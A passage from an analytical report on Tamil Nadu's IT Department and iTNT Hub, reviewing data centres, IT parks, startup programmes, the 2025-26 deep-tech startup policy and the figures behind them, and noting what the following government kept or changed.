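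Vijay's government revived both parts of the policy in August 2026 and added protections for individuals. Deccan Chronicle reports that people affected by an AI-assisted government decision will have the right to know that AI was used, to get a written explanation in Tamil or English, and to ask a designated officer to review the decision. These rights fill a gap, because a system's good DEEP-MAX score doesn't help a person it has wrongly refused.

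The new rights will depend on what the government counts as AI. Most of the software that decides who gets welfare in Tamil Nadu only matches records and applies rules. If the government doesn't count such software as AI, a woman who loses a payment because two databases spell her name differently might get no notice or explanation. The government promised these rights in a policy note, which has no legal force of its own.

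### ELCOT's data centres, parks and conferences

ELCOT's main contribution to government computing, its two state data centres, was already in place when Thiaga Rajan became IT minister in 2023. The first dates from 2011 and holds about 62 racks of servers. The second opened in 2020 and has room for 135. Together with a state cloud service, they hosted more than 437 applications by spring 2025, including the electronic file system. Running them took a large share of the IT Department's budget.

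The department also offered startups up to Rs 5 lakh a year towards data-centre services. By August 2026, 75 startups had received a total of Rs 1.80 crore, an average of Rs 2.4 lakh each. This is probably the voucher scheme in the March 2025 budget, in which case it had paid out less than a fifth of the Rs 10 crore announced. The scheme did get money to companies, which the records do not show for many of the department's AI promises.

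Thiaga Rajan had little control over IT parks outside ELCOT. ELCOT opened no new zones in his first two years, but its eight existing zones grew. Tenants reported 113,841 direct jobs in spring 2025, and the zones' exports rose by 21 per cent in a year to Rs 33,268 crore. The zone near Tirunelveli grew from 110 workers in 2023 to about 970. The job figures are somewhat uncertain, because the Government of Tamil Nadu's policy notes for 2024-25 and 2025-26 give the same figure, 74,115, for the largest zone.

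ELCOT also made progress on the three office towers Thiaga Rajan inherited. The chief minister opened the one in Tiruchirappalli in February 2024. By spring 2025, the Coimbatore tower was complete and several companies had taken space there, but the Chennai tower was still under construction.

The UMAGINE TN conferences were the most visible part of ELCOT's promotional work. Registrations rose from 19,239 in 2023 to 24,482 in February 2024, then fell to about 12,500 in January 2025. The 2025 event had 46 sessions and around 150 exhibitors, with AI and deep tech among its main themes. The department's policy note gives attendance that year as both 13,000 and 17,000 on the same page. Attendance is weak evidence of whether the conferences brought investment or jobs.

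The policy for animation, gaming and extended reality (virtual and augmented reality) took most of his term to complete. Officials were drafting it in 2024, the government was still considering the draft in spring 2025, and it came out in early 2026, a few months before the election. CSIS's *Tamil Nadu releases their Animation, Visual Effects, Gaming, Comics and Extended Reality* (2026) lists its targets as more than 200 startups, 100 companies, a 20 per cent share of the Indian market and around 200,000 jobs. The jobs target is much higher than the number of jobs all of ELCOT's zones provided in 2025, after decades of work. The next government would have to do nearly all of the work to reach these targets.

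In spring 2025, ELCOT, the government's hardware buyer, expected to handle only about Rs 400 crore of purchases in 2025-26. That forecast probably left out the Rs 2,000 crore student laptop scheme announced that March, though ELCOT was the obvious agency to supply it. The policy note is clearer about TNeGA's role in the scheme, which was to use its data-matching work to help identify which students should get a laptop.

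## What did the iTNT Hub and the deep-tech startup policy produce?

The iTNT Hub opened at Anna University in Chennai on 15 May 2023, the month Thiaga Rajan became IT minister. The Hindu put its cost at Rs 54.61 crore, almost four times the AI Mission's budget. The Union government contributed 50 per cent, the state 37 per cent and industry 13 per cent. The state's share, about Rs 20.2 crore, is consistent with the Rs 20 crore given in TANII's *Establishment of the Tamil Nadu Technology Hub (iTNT)*, a page from the state's innovation fund. The money probably covered equipment and running costs as well as construction, since the head office occupies one floor of a science building, though Deccan Chronicle's *CM Stalin inaugurates iTNT hub* describes the whole amount as the cost of construction.

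Thiaga Rajan can claim more credit for the hub than for most of what he inherited. The state announced it in the 2022-23 budget, when he was finance minister. In April 2025 he told the Assembly that he and Thangaraj had sought the Union money together, according to iTNT Hub's *From Vision to Impact*, a brochure from early 2026. In the same speech he asked the Union government for more money.

### From idea to investment

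The hub had a programme for each stage of a startup's early life. People with an untested idea began in BEACON, a four-week bootcamp where mentors helped them work out whether the idea could become a business. Researchers who completed it could seek a grant to turn their work into a company. PATHFINDER lasted 6 to 18 months and helped startups develop a product and raise money. iAccelerate was a 16-week course for companies that had a tested prototype and needed customers and investors.

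Companies in PATHFINDER and iAccelerate could then seek up to Rs 40 lakh from the hub's FOUNDATION Fund, which Thiaga Rajan launched in January 2025. DT Next's *iTNT sets up Foundation Fund to nurture deep tech startups* (2025) reports that the first round was Rs 2 crore, enough for only five investments of the maximum size, with support from the Union IT ministry. Thirteen investor groups later signed letters of intent to join a network around the fund, but the hub's brochure doesn't name any company that received money from the fund or state the total invested.

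The department had suggested a larger deep-tech fund in the summer of 2024. The state government's policy note that year had a section on "Emerging and Deep Tech Funds". In July the hub signed an agreement with the state's infrastructure fund manager to support investment in promising startups. Eighteen months later, the government was still promising to set up a deep-tech fund.

Some of the hub's most useful help may have been in kind. Two state manufacturing centres offered its startups half-price use of their equipment, and Microsoft offered up to $150,000 in cloud credits, about three times the FOUNDATION Fund's maximum investment at 2024 exchange rates. It is unclear how many companies used either offer.

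### Counting startups

The table compares the Government of Tamil Nadu's figures from April 2025 with the hub's own from early 2026.

| Measure | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Startups in its programmes | 80+ | 174 |
| Entrepreneurs mentored or helped | 2,600+ | 2,200+ or 7,695 |
| Product launches | 18 | 30 |
| Intellectual property created by startups | – | 54 |
| Agreements with colleges | 137 | 210 |
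| Events | 131 | 403 |

The number of startups more than doubled in about a year. Some of that growth came from the first three iAccelerate groups, which had 25, 21 and 22 companies. In January 2026 the hub also took six startups into a new venture studio, which helps build companies from scratch. It took another three startups and six individual inventors into a quantum technology group.

The entrepreneur figures are much less reliable. The brochure says in one place that the hub had mentored more than 2,200 entrepreneurs, and in another that 7,695 had "benefited". The lower figure is below the one from April 2025, although a running total can't fall. The brochure also lists 2,261 startups as "supported/mentored", so the lower figure is probably a count of startups mislabelled as entrepreneurs. The 7,695 may include people who only attended an event.

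The figures for the hub's regional branches have a similar problem. The three branches reported agreements with 168 colleges, but the statewide total had grown by only 73 since April 2025. Many of the 168 must have joined before the branches opened, unless the statewide total was out of date.

Even the better counts mostly measure activity. Thiaga Rajan launched ten of the 30 products at a single conference, and a launch doesn't show that anyone bought the product. The 54 pieces of intellectual property could be patents, copyrights or trademarks, and the brochure doesn't separate applications from granted rights.

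The brochure has no totals for investment raised, revenue, jobs or company survival. It says "many" iAccelerate companies have found investors, but gives no names or amounts. It also gives 174 as both the number of startups the hub "currently supports" and the total it has incubated and accelerated. If both were right, no company would ever have left, even though the first iAccelerate group should have finished its four-month course in early 2025. The figure therefore can't be used to work out how many companies survived.

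The clearest business results came from trips abroad in late 2024. Blunav Technologies won a project with Karratha Airport in Australia, and FocuzAR expanded to Dubai. The other three results in the brochure are weaker, since two companies were in discussions and one had applied to a programme in Perth. More than a year later, the hub reported no further outcome for those three.

The hub's competitions give limited evidence of how many strong startups there were. "Unlock the Future" drew more than 500 applications in 2024, and a public-sector AI contest with Amazon drew 121. Vyuhaa Med Data was among the winners of both. Climatequant won a place in "Unlock the Future" and in a contest with Rolls-Royce. Repeat winners may simply be good companies, but the hub was sometimes counting the same company's success twice.

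### Promises and dates

| Promise | When made | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-tech policy "this year" | 28 June 2024 | Launch on 8 January 2026 |
| Annual intellectual property conference | 28 June 2024 | First conference on 30 July 2025 |
| Branches in smaller cities | Mid-2024, with six cities named by April 2025 | Three opened between September and November 2025 |
| Centres of excellence, starting with AI | By April 2025 | None in the hub's list of milestones in early 2026 |
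| Hardware design subsidy | 25 April 2025 | Pilot in February 2026 |

The hub delivered most of these in some form, but usually late. The policy took just over 18 months, and the government launched it less than four months before the DMK lost the election.

The hardware subsidy covers 75 per cent of a startup's design costs, up to Rs 15 lakh. This is a sensible use of public money because a hardware company may have to build several expensive prototypes before it can sell anything. There is no public count of the companies that received the subsidy.

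The Tamil Nadu Technology Transfer Facilitation Centre, which helps universities license their inventions to companies, opened at the hub on 17 July 2025. According to the government order for the centre, it would cost an estimated Rs 3.45 crore over three years, paid from the state's innovation fund. Researchers had already listed 2,814 patents on JIGSAW, the hub's online matching service for academics, startups and investors. In its first months, the centre reached agreements with research bodies and companies, but the hub reported no licensing deals.

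The regional branches opened on college campuses in Tiruchirappalli, Madurai and Coimbatore. By early 2026 they were supporting 17 startups between them, about a tenth of the hub's total, which is a reasonable start for branches a few months old. The branches planned for Hosur, Tirunelveli and Salem had not yet opened.

### What the Rs 100 crore means

The *Tamil Nadu Deep Tech Startup Policy 2025-26* runs for five years and makes the iTNT Hub responsible for carrying it out. It aims to support 100 startups, train more than 10,000 people and "mobilise" Rs 100 crore of public and private investment. That averages Rs 20 crore a year, or Rs 1 crore per startup.

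The policy describes the Rs 100 crore as a target that includes venture capital, although Elets eGov reported it as a "financial outlay". The state could therefore meet the target mostly with outside money. The main text of the policy sets no total for state spending.

The nearest thing to a state commitment is a training fund of Rs 10 crore a year. Over five years, that would total Rs 50 crore, or Rs 50,000 for each of the 10,000 people the state aims to train. The policy also proposes Rs 5 crore a year for five government departments to try startups' products, though it is unclear whether that is the total or the amount per department. Both sums would still need budget approval and a government order.

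Most of the other money is in grants with a maximum but no guaranteed number of recipients. The policy sorts the grants by technology readiness level, a nine-point scale from basic research to a product in regular use.

| Stage or purpose | Maximum support per startup |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work and early trials, levels 1 to 4 | Rs 10 lakh a year |
| Hardware design | Rs 15 lakh |
| Patent costs | Rs 10 lakh |
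| Pilot projects, levels 5 and 6 | Rs 50 lakh |
| Bringing a proven product to market, level 7 | Rs 1 crore to Rs 5 crore |

The last grant is large relative to the target of 100 startups. Giving 20 startups Rs 5 crore each would cost Rs 100 crore, as would giving all 100 the minimum of Rs 1 crore. That is more than three-quarters of the IT Department's original budget for 2025-26, so the department could afford very few of these grants without a much larger budget.

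The IT department would also depend for money on the Industries Department, whose greater resources Thiaga Rajan had complained about in the Assembly. Under the deep-tech policy, part of the early research funding will come from an existing fund under the state's industrial policy. The industrial policy would also provide an extra subsidy for large companies that buy from deep-tech startups, invest in them or let them use test facilities. This may have been the only practical way for a small department to offer larger incentives.

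The policy describes the promised deep-tech fund as a "Fund of Funds", which means the state would invest in venture capital funds that then choose the startups. Each fund would have to invest at least twice the state's contribution in deep-tech companies in Tamil Nadu, which is a good safeguard against public money leaving the state. The policy does not give the fund's size.

The approval schedule needed more work. The hub is supposed to decide on applications within 45 to 60 days, but the advisory group that gives final approval normally meets only every two months, so a startup could wait most of that time before the group met. The policy allows more frequent meetings if there are many applications, which would help.

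The policy also spreads its effort thinly. It names six priority sectors and 14 technologies, from batteries and cybersecurity to brain-computer interfaces and colour-changing textiles. With 100 startups, that averages about seven per technology. The broad list leaves room for unexpected ideas but gives the hub little guidance on which laboratories or specialists to fund first.

### Was it India's first?

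The claim that this was India's first state-level deep-tech startup policy comes from iTNT Hub itself, and appears in the brochure and on the policy's official web page, *DeepTech Startup Policy* (2026). DT Next's *TN’s Deep Tech startup policy eyes Rs 100 crore* reported only that the policy was "billed as" the first of its kind.

The evidence for the claim is thin. The policy's methods section describes a review of Tamil Nadu's own policies, the draft national deep-tech policy and foreign examples, but doesn't mention a comparison with other Indian states. Tamil Nadu may well have been the first state to publish a separate policy under this name. That would be a fairly narrow achievement, because states can support the same companies through general startup or industrial policies. Tamil Nadu was already supporting them through a seed fund for emerging sectors.

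### The hub under the new government

Vijay's government appears to have kept both the hub and the policy. The policy remained on the hub's website after the election, with its targets unchanged. There is no sign yet that the government has given the policy its own budget.

The government has announced new money for the same kinds of companies. On 25 August 2026, Kumar told the Assembly about a Rs 50 crore fund for startups, researchers, innovators and scholars, according to Angel One's *Tamil Nadu Government Bets Big on Deep-Tech and AI* (2026). The fund is 25 times the size of the FOUNDATION Fund's first round. If the hub manages the new fund, the money could finally pay for some of the larger grants in Thiaga Rajan's policy, but the government may run the fund separately.

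The government also plans a much bigger site. Telangana Today's *Tamil Nadu to set up AI and innovation city ‘Arivagam’* (2026) reports that the revised budget included an AI and innovation city as part of an effort to attract AI and deep-tech industries. The hub's place in that plan is uncertain.

A merger is also possible. In November 2026, the newspaper Dinamalar asked whether StartupTN, the state's general startup agency, would merge with an "IT centre", probably the iTNT Hub. It complained in the headline that founders had to go to two places for the same service.

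The deep-tech policy's own footnotes support that complaint by showing that three earlier state policies had already proposed help with patents, and that the 2023 startup policy provided for summits and a register of mentors. The proposed non-profit AI Mission would also cover deep tech, which could give founders a third body to deal with. Merging the hub with StartupTN would reduce the duplication, but a general startup agency might be less patient with companies that need years of laboratory work before they can sell anything.
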